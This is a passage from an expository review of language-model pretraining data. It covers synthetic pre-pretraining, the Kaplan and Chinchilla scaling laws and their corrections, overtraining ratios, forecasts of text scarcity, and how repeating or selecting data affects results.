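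These models had fewer than 1 billion parameters and trained on only 655 million tokens. A month later, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reported results for models with up to 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. At 3 billion parameters, training on brackets first raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points. The same number of extra steps on ordinary text raised it by 0.2. In a longer run, the model that started with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the one without them scored 62.0 after 84 billion.

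Yamaguchi and colleagues found the benefit in all 14 comparisons from their three longest runs, though it averaged only 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, and the researchers used several seeds for only one pair of models. Their results therefore make a lasting gain in English plausible but do not resolve the concern about seeds or other languages.

They also found no consistent improvement in grammar. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a bracket language modelled on linguistic theory saved 29 percent of tokens but left the grammar score about the same (0.755 against 0.758). Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the gain to practice in finding a particular earlier position in a sequence. A task that only required noticing repeated tokens lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points.

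Other artificial data may offer only a temporary advantage. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a small model that first trained through self-play learned faster from text, images and audio, but its lead had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

### What takes millions of words and what takes billions

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) compared RoBERTa models pre-trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words of real text. To find out what each model had learned about language, they froze it and trained small classifiers to predict properties such as part of speech from its vectors. They also tested whether the models gave a higher probability to "Only Bill would ever complain" than to the ungrammatical "Even Bill would ever complain".

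| Ability | Text needed |
|---|---|
| Sentence structure, read from the model's vectors | About 90% of the improvement by 10 million words |
| Meaning, such as who did what to whom | Most of the improvement by 100 million words |
| Preferring grammatical sentences | Within 9 points of people at 100 million words; 6 points more with further text |
| Common sense about what a pronoun refers to | Clear improvement only between 1 billion and 30 billion words |
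| SuperGLUE tasks, after fine-tuning | Mostly fastest improvement above 1 billion words; little sign of levelling off at 30 billion |

This helps explain why the task's own text was enough for so many classification datasets. Most of them contain about 10 million words or more, enough for a model to learn most of what it ever learns about sentence structure. SWAG, which depends on common sense, had one of the largest shortfalls.

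The late improvement on SuperGLUE does not have to come from knowledge, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model may represent a feature of language long before it can use that feature in a task. Their result also conflicts with one from T5, which did about as well on such tasks with 500 million words as with 34 billion. T5 processed the same total number of tokens in both cases, repeating the smaller set, while the RoBERTa models with less text stopped training early. Longer training may therefore explain some of the apparent need for billions of words.

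### Starting point, knowledge and general-purpose models

Pre-training on data without any language still gives a network a better starting point. This includes the ability to copy, to find an earlier item in a sequence and, for some networks, to train successfully at all. Grammar and common word meanings require real text, but 10 million to 100 million words from almost any source provide most of them. Common sense and facts are the most likely reason to need billions of words. These boundaries are approximate because a larger corpus usually brings more varied text and longer training as well as more facts.

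The classification results show little about whether a general-purpose model could do without a large corpus. A classifier gets thousands of labelled examples of one question, and its test examples come from the same source. A general-purpose model has to answer questions for which nobody has prepared a training set, so there is no task text to pre-train on or to use as search queries. Krishna and colleagues (2022) similarly take GPT-3's ability to do tasks without training examples as a clear sign that it uses knowledge from its pre-training text. But their results show that a high score after fine-tuning is weak evidence of such knowledge, because a model pre-trained only on the task's own text can often match it.

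The bracket experiments come closer to testing general-purpose models because they measure how much ordinary pre-training a better starting point can replace. In the 3-billion-parameter comparison, brackets replaced at least 21 billion of 84 billion tokens, but the model still needed up to 63 billion.

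## Why model size and dataset size grow together: from Kaplan to Chinchilla

Part of the case for pre-training is that a larger model needs a larger dataset. Two reasons can support this claim. The first is that a large model overfits a small dataset. The second is that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can use it for more parameters or more tokens, and putting too much into either wastes some of it. The second reason would hold even if fresh text were unlimited and no model ever processed the same sentence twice.

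### Learning curves in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how quickly error falls as the training set grows in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They drew random samples from a large training set, each about twice as big as the last, and searched for the model size that performed best on each. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

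In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, and β is a negative number that sets the steepness of the curve. For speech recognition β was about −0.30, so doubling the data cut the error by 19 percent. For models that predict words it was only −0.066, so doubling the text cut the loss by about 4 percent, and a 10 percent cut took five times as much text. Language modelling therefore needed far more data than the other fields for the same relative improvement. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper.

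The best model size also grew predictably with the amount of text, m. For most of the word-level networks it grew as m^0.69, so the best model for ten times as much text was about five times as large.

### How much text keeps overfitting small

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied the size of the model and the size of the dataset together. Their Transformers had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the word vectors, and trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. One formula fitted nearly all the results:

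loss = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the dataset. The fitted constants are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. The table shows the losses this formula predicts.

| Parameters | 230 million tokens | 2.3 billion tokens | 23 billion tokens | Unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.26 | 2.86 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
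| 1 billion | 3.21 | 2.62 | 2.37 | 2.32 |

Ten times as many parameters lower the loss by 16 percent when text is unlimited, but by less than 2 percent when there are only 230 million tokens. The extra parameters don't raise the loss even with so little text, because Kaplan and colleagues used dropout and stopped training when the loss on test text no longer fell.

The penalty for having too little text depends on the ratio of the formula's two terms, which is proportional to N^0.74/D. To keep the penalty constant, the dataset has to grow as the 0.74 power of the number of parameters, so a model with 8 times as many parameters needs about 5 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens keep the penalty as small as the variation between runs with different random seeds. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 23 billion tokens, about the size of their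 whole dataset.

Hestness's figures imply a much greater need for data, with a model five times as large requiring ten times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues note the disagreement but do not explain it. Part of the reason may be that Hestness's word-level models trained without dropout, which left them more prone to overfitting.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The cost of training has a simple approximate formula. Each parameter normally takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so computing a prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter. Tracing the error back through the network takes about twice as many again. The total for N parameters and D tokens is

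C = 6 × N × D

With C fixed, doubling the model's size means halving the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens. They concluded that the best use of a compute budget was to train a very large model and stop early, while its loss was still about 10 percent above the lowest it could reach. They estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text.

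This advice conflicted with their own rule about overfitting. A model that grows as C^0.73 needs text that grows as C^0.54 to avoid overfitting, which is twice the exponent they recommended. Kaplan and colleagues noted the conflict themselves. They calculated that the two trends would meet at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and that their scaling laws had to fail by that point.

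Developers followed the advice for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Gopher, from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

### Chinchilla: three ways to find the best size

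Researchers at DeepMind then repeated the analysis with larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of a budget in three ways:

1. **Fixed sizes, different lengths.** They trained each model size for four different numbers of tokens and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of computation, they noted which run had the lowest loss.
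2. **Fixed budgets, different sizes.** They chose nine budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving the smaller models more tokens so that the cost stayed the same. For each budget, the loss fell and then rose again as the models got larger. They fitted a parabola to the points and took its lowest point as the best size.
3. **A formula for the loss.** They fitted an equation to all the final losses and calculated the best sizes from it.

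The best model size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively. The amount of training text should therefore roughly double whenever the model size doubles. The same analysis gave an exponent of 0.50 on a different collection of web pages and 0.53 on computer code.

The equation in the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the loss of a perfect model. The term A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. This last term reflects how far a model still is from what it would learn with more training. It does not measure overfitting, since most of the text in these experiments was new to the model.

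To find the best division of a budget, replace D with C/(6N) and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. The result is the condition

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the optimum, making the model 1 percent larger and training it on 1 percent less text lowers the size term by as much as it raises the data term. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N, is the same at every compute budget. The fitted values are nearly equal, so this ratio changes only slowly as the budget grows.

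### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction at full scale. For the computing power DeepMind had used to train Gopher, they expected the best model to have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained one with 70 billion on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla.

The fitted equation predicts the effect of the change. The table uses other researchers' later corrections to the constants: E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

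| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Chinchilla was smaller but trained on more text, which raised the model-size term of the fitted loss by 0.031 and lowered the data term by 0.088, for a net reduction of 0.057.

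Even a 0.03 difference in loss had a large effect on benchmark scores. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in 4. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning and knowledge tests, it averaged 65.1 percent against Gopher's 54.4. Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took less compute to fine-tune and run.

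The comparison has weaknesses. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, and a slightly different tokenizer. Its training set had four times as much text and was more likely to include test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to Chinchilla's language modelling results. They also had only two comparable runs at this scale.

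A smaller experiment compared the two scaling laws directly. For a budget of 10^21 operations, Kaplan's law recommended about 4.7 billion parameters and Hoffmann's about 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The gap between the recommendations widens quickly as the budget grows. Gopher's budget was 576 times larger, which multiplies Kaplan's recommended size by 576^0.73, to about 480 billion parameters, and Hoffmann's by 576^0.50, to about 69 billion.

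### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule that Kaplan's group had used for every run, in which the rate fell to zero only after about 130 billion tokens. A model measured after 5 billion tokens was still training at nearly the full rate, so its loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule that ended there. This made runs on less text look worse than they were.

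Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounted for little of the gap. In more than 900 training runs, they reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the procedure one part at a time. Kaplan's group had measured an exponent of 0.88 for model size and adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for an unsuitable batch size. The table shows how the exponent changed on two collections of web text.

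| Procedure, with each change added to the last | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

In a small model, the output layer accounts for most of the computation. Leaving it out made the estimate too low by about 10 percent for Porian's larger models and 90 percent for the smallest. Kaplan's warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, lasted for 1.6 billion tokens, more than some small models should have trained on in total. The batches were also so large that small models trained for the best length took only a few hundred steps.

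All three problems affected small models most. They made the best size at low budgets look too small, so it seemed to grow faster with the budget than it does. In the last row of the table, the exponent matches Hoffmann's even though the learning rate never falls, so the schedule cannot have been the main cause of this overestimate. A falling rate still gives a lower loss.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Kaplan's group had left the word vectors out of the parameter count. For a model with two layers and vectors of 128 numbers, one of the sizes Kaplan's group trained, this omits 6.4 million parameters and counts only about 390,000. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it omits only about 5 percent. When Pearce and Song counted parameters this way in Hoffmann's equation, over Kaplan's range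 of model sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the word vectors. This one correction was enough because they started from Kaplan's adjusted figure of 0.73, whereas Porian's group explained the original 0.88.

Hoffmann's paper also had an error. The equation from its third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the other two methods implied about 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the paper and fitted the equation again. The new fit was much better and implied about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other methods. One of the Hoffmann paper's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values.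 Rounding in the published constants made the match worse still. The margins of error were also far too narrow, and Hoffmann's group would have needed around 600,000 training runs to justify them.

The corrections to both papers therefore support equal growth, but they do not make 20 tokens per parameter a universal constant. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence from the Chinese company DeepSeek that better text favours larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's equation is also only an approximation. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) compared several formulas on models with 60 to 271 million parameters, some of them trained on repeated text. In their best formula, the larger of the size and data terms dominates the loss. Adding the two terms, as Hoffmann's equation does, gave about three times as much error, and Kaplan's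 way of combining them gave about six times as much. If the larger term dominates, adding parameters to a model that is short of text helps even less than Hoffmann's equation predicts, and so does adding text to a model that is too small.

### What the rule asks for, and what annotators could supply

With 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, and the cost formula becomes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Gopher's training used about 5.76 × 10^23 operations. The best model for that budget has

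N = √(5.76 × 10^23 / 120) = 6.9 × 10^10

or 69 billion parameters, and 20 times as many tokens, 1.39 trillion. These are almost exactly Chinchilla's dimensions. A budget ten times larger would multiply both numbers by √10, giving 219 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens.

Under the same rule, the smaller BERT model, with 110 million parameters, would be trained on 2.2 billion tokens, and the larger, with 340 million parameters, on 6.8 billion. The table compares these amounts with the amount of text in some annotated datasets. Where only a dataset's word count is known, its token count is estimated by treating each token as three quarters of a word.

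| Text | Tokens | Share of 2.2 billion | Share of 6.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, tagged for part of speech | 4.9 million | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| IMDb, labelled training reviews | 8 million | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | under 50 million | under 2.3% | under 0.7% |
| WMT 2016 German–English translations, both languages | 260 million | 12% | 4% |
| BooksCorpus and Wikipedia, unannotated | 4.4 billion | 200% | 65% |

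Even this comparison overstates what the annotated sets offer, because the rule counts predictions and IMDb's 8 million tokens carry only 25,000 labels. To use all the tokens, a developer would have to train the model to predict them, which requires no labels. The 18.6 million rated Amazon reviews are an exceptionally large labelled set, but they would provide less than one label for every 100 of the smaller BERT's 2.2 billion tokens.

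The figures for BERT are rough because Hoffmann's experiments used left-to-right models and BERT predicts only 15 percent of its tokens. BERT was also trained on the same text about 40 times, so it processed far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Adjusting for these differences does not change the conclusion for larger models. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens came from web pages, books, news and computer code, and most of these sources were so large that training did not cover them even once.

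Kaplan's formula estimates how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting. For the smaller BERT, which has about 85 million parameters without its word vectors, the formula gives 3.7 billion tokens, more than Hoffmann's rule gives. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it gives about 530 billion, well under half of the text used to train Chinchilla. At large sizes, then, the stronger reason to collect more text was to use computing power efficiently.

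### Why developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter

Chinchilla's rule minimises the loss for a fixed amount of training computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only in this sense. Offering a model to the public also takes computation, about 2 operations per parameter for every token the model processes. A smaller model needs less computation per token, even if it takes more to train to the same quality.

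The corrected equation gives an idea of the trade. Suppose that a developer wants Chinchilla's loss from a model half the size:

- With 35 billion parameters, the size term rises from 0.081 to 0.104.
- To compensate, the data term has to fall from 0.075 to 0.053, which takes about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter.
- Training then costs 7.7 × 10^23 operations, which is 30 percent more than Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23.
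- In use, the smaller model saves 70 billion operations on every token. After about 2.5 trillion tokens, the savings exceed the extra cost of training.

More text can make up for a smaller model only up to a point. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the size term alone is 0.18, more than Chinchilla's two terms combined, so according to the equation no amount of text would let it match Chinchilla. Models of that size have since overtaken Chinchilla on many benchmarks, but they used better text and training methods, which change the equation's constants.

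Developers moved in this direction within about a year. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists Llama 2, whose 7-billion-parameter version trained on 2 trillion tokens (about 290 per parameter), and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which trained on 8 trillion (nearly 900 per parameter). Alibaba's Qwen3 models of 2025 trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version.

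Huang and colleagues collected figures for 257 base models. The table gives the median number of training tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Median tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts models (counting only the parameters active for each token) | 1,640 |

Newer methods of training and using models strengthen the case for small ones. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* considers systems that generate many answers to the same question. A smaller model uses less compute per answer, so it can generate more answers with the same compute budget. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers, also requires the model to generate large amounts of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give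 this text generation and the cost of serving users as reasons why frontier models now train on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends.

Besides taking more compute, training for so long can make a model harder to fine-tune, as the experiments with OLMo-1B suggested, and each further token lowers the loss by less. Improvement does not stop at any known ratio, though. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites work that still found gains beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter.

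### What remains of the rule

Developers still use Hoffmann's methods to plan their largest models, where training costs matter most. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes fitting parabolas at fixed budgets as one of the most widely used ways to fit a scaling law, but finds it slightly biased because the true curve is not a parabola. With the data Meta published for Llama 3, this bias leads to a model somewhat smaller than the best one, which costs the equivalent of 6.5 percent of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

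Llama 3 also shows how developers adapt the rule. Its budget was 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough to train a model with 563 billion parameters on 11.3 trillion tokens. Meta's largest version had 405 billion parameters, so by the formula C = 6ND, Meta must have trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. That is about twice Chinchilla's ratio, but much closer to it than the ratios of most small models.

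For smaller models, the rule is mainly a reference point. Developers can choose the number of parameters to suit the phone or server that will run the model, then train it on as much good text as they can find or afford. The median ratio is highest for the smallest models partly because a family of models in several sizes often shares one corpus.

Both scaling laws also predict only pre-training loss. Porian and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work and of the two earlier papers, because most of the abilities people want from large models do not appear at the model sizes used in such experiments.

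Hoffmann and colleagues extended their estimates to models nobody had trained. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion, more than 40% of the estimated 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web.

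## What happens when unannotated text runs short

Pre-training needs a lot of raw text, and people may not have written enough usable text to train much larger models. This is the main objection to relying on pre-training for further progress.

### How much public text there is

The estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web comes from the research group Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, used it to work out how much text is available for training:

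1. Google's index, which they take as a stand-in for the indexed web, has about 250 billion pages.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. That makes 1,750 tokens per page, or roughly 440 trillion in total. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the median to 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
3. After the removal of duplicates, developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of web text without making the model noticeably worse.
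4. A model can train on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as multiplying the stock by up to five.

The estimated stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate of when a single training run would use all of it combines two projections. One extends the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from expected computing power and assumes 20 training tokens per model parameter. The median date is 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. Training smaller models on five times as many tokens per parameter would bring the date forward by about a year.

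Epoch AI's forecasts have changed considerably. In November 2022, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, drawn from web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimated supply fivefold. Evidence that models can train on the same text more than once raised it by a further factor of two to five.

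The latest revision, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), keeps the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens but finds that training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI concludes that developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027, but expects them to find enough other kinds of data to last until 2030.

At 2.7-fold growth a year, demand increases tenfold in about two years and four months, so a stock of text ten times larger would postpone the shortage by only that long. The forecast therefore depends more on whether demand keeps growing at that rate than on where the stock falls within its tenfold range.

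### Other places to look

Paying people to write more would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Closed social platforms and messaging services hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens each, but using private messages would seriously violate privacy. Even using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

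The contribution of images and video is harder to estimate because nobody knows how much text an image can replace. Villalobos and colleagues counted an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens and concluded that the existing stock of images and video could not prevent a shortage. Epoch AI later suggested that such data might increase the public stock of training data tenfold or more, but only if training on it improves useful abilities as much as training on text does.

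A developer could also keep the text fixed and enlarge the model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could improve results by as much as using up to 100 times more computing power, before progress levels off. In the corrected version of Hoffmann's equation, the data term is 0.010 for a model trained on 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. Adding parameters cannot reduce the data term.

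### Languages that are already short of text

Text is already short in most languages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content, compared with 49 percent for English. If the same share applied to tokens, the indexed web would contain about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese, of which filtering might leave 0.7 to 2.7 trillion. This estimate is rough, but Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so most of them must have been something other than fresh Chinese web text.

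Much of what people write in Chinese is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share it with outside developers. Some publishers have also begun to prohibit AI training on their work. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and finance.

Smaller languages have far less text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives a realistic figure on the order of 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering one large web collection. By the paper's version of the Chinchilla rule, that is enough for a model with about 7 million parameters, a fifteenth the size of the smaller BERT. Developers can start from a model trained mainly on English. In experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, such transfer greatly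 reduced the amount of Python code needed. But English text cannot supply facts and expressions that occur only in the smaller language.

### What a repeated token is worth

Early models such as GPT-1 and BERT trained on the same text dozens of times. Repeating about half a billion tokens 64 times did little harm to T5, but repeating much smaller sets a thousand times or more clearly hurt its results on later tasks. As web collections grew, most developers of large models switched to a single pass over their data, so it was unclear how much repetition would harm those models.

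Muennighoff's group trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out. They fitted a formula for how much fresh text would be as useful as a given amount of repeated text:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. R* is a fitted constant of about 15 that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Suppose that a developer has 100 billion distinct tokens. With 4 passes, R is 3:

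- 3/15 is 0.2, and 1 − e^(−0.2) is 0.181.
- The repeats are worth 100 billion × 15 × 0.181, or 272 billion fresh tokens.
- Adding the first pass gives 372 billion, out of 400 billion tokens processed.

With 40 passes, R is 39, and the same calculation gives 1,489 billion out of 4,000 billion.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens | Average worth of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
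| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | – |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion | 91% |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,048 billion | 63% |
| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,489 billion | 36% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1,600 billion | 0% |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text. With an 8.7-billion-parameter model, four passes over 44 billion tokens gave a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one pass over 178 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that developers with little text should use extra computation to increase the number of passes somewhat faster than the number of parameters. When they did this with 25 billion distinct tokens, a model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommended reached a lower loss than a model of the recommended size.

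Computer code can add to the supply of training data. In "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models", replacing up to half of the text with Python did not lower the average score on 19 natural-language tasks. The paper estimates that doubling a corpus by adding code and training on it four times would be about as good as having eight times as much text.

Yan et al. (2026), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, found that the safe number of passes over a corpus depends on the size and distribution of its data. Their theory covers linear regression, a much simpler method, but experiments with language models supported the result. Developers with very large corpora can therefore gain more from repetition than those working with languages that have little text, such as Basque. Epoch AI's forecast already accounts for repetition, because its estimate of 300 trillion tokens includes the benefit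 of several passes.

### When repetition does harm

Some models that Muennighoff's group trained for 44 passes over their data got worse partway through training. The group's formula, under which extra passes eventually stop helping but never hurt, greatly underestimated these models' final loss. The group expected that better regularisation could prevent this deterioration.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate overfitting penalty to the scaling law. Beyond some point, this penalty outweighs the benefit of another pass over the same data. Strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70 percent. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it away from zero.

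Repeating some passages more than others is a separate problem, and even a corpus cleaned of duplicates usually contains some passages many times. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues found in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that repeating part of a corpus does the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats. A developer who trains on the whole corpus four times avoids this problem, but one who repeats only a favourite portion may not.

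### Using more computation on the same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with limited text but unlimited computing power. They point out that computation for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by only 3 percent. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text.

With the usual settings, more computation soon stopped helping. Too many passes over the data raised the loss, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the standard value. With that setting, each larger model did better than the last, and the trend suggested a loss of 3.43 for a model of unlimited size.

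Several smaller models together did better still. Kim's group trained copies of a 300-million-parameter model on the same text, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaged their scores for each possible next token. Three copies beat the predicted limit of 3.43 for a single model. With unlimited copies, and settings that let each one overfit slightly more, the predicted limit was 3.27. This may be because each copy learns somewhat different features of the text.

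They estimate that a developer who combined larger models with more copies could match the best result of standard training with 5.17 times less text. The standard training already used a well-chosen number of passes, so this saving comes on top of the one from repetition. If demand grows 2.7-fold a year, it would postpone a shortage by about 20 months.

The figure relies on extrapolation to unlimited size, and 300 trillion tokens is 1.5 million times as much text as these models had. Kim's group tested larger token counts and predicts that the saving will persist, but the trend would have to hold far beyond the range tested. Two other results involve less extrapolation. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight copies kept 83 percent of the improvement, which removes most of the extra computation needed to use them. The group also continued training an existing model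 on mathematics, and a set of models that made several passes over 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion.

### A 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines hiding some of the input as another way to limit overfitting. Earlier work found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, cope better with repeated text than left-to-right models. One explanation is that hiding different tokens each time turns the same passage into a new problem. But the earlier comparisons used little weight decay. The table shows the loss of 257-million-parameter models trained on 100 million distinct tokens.

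| Model | Standard weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay removed the apparent advantage of diffusion. The two rows are not exactly comparable, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the model's true loss.

Xu's group then tested whether hiding tokens still helped a left-to-right model that already had strong weight decay. They trained it to predict the next token in both the original passage and a copy with random tokens hidden:

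loss = L(original) + λ × L(masked copy)

The number λ sets how much the second task counts. For the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. This model had 14 parameters per distinct token, whereas under the Chinchilla rule it would have had 20 tokens per parameter. It improved on six of eight benchmark measures, including a gain of 10.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. For the smallest model, with 72 million parameters, the loss fell by only 0.006.

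Xu and colleagues estimate that when a developer has 200 to 400 million tokens, training on the masked copies helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. This gain is useful but much smaller than the gain from weight decay, and each training step takes more computation. They also found that a shortage of text harms large models more than small ones, whereas Hoffmann's equation, which adds separate terms for size and data, predicts equal harm.

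### Choosing better text

Developers can also get more from a corpus by selecting the most useful parts. Patel and Han measured how much the choice of data has contributed. They took a public training recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, Ultra-FineWeb, was far larger and was selected with more sophisticated filters.

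Patel and Han compared the models by their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because the models trained on different text and so could not be compared by loss. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data gave the same improvement as 12.0 times as much computation, and better recipes gave the same improvement as 3.7 times as much. The two effects were largely independent, and adding them explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so a better corpus helped both old and new recipes.

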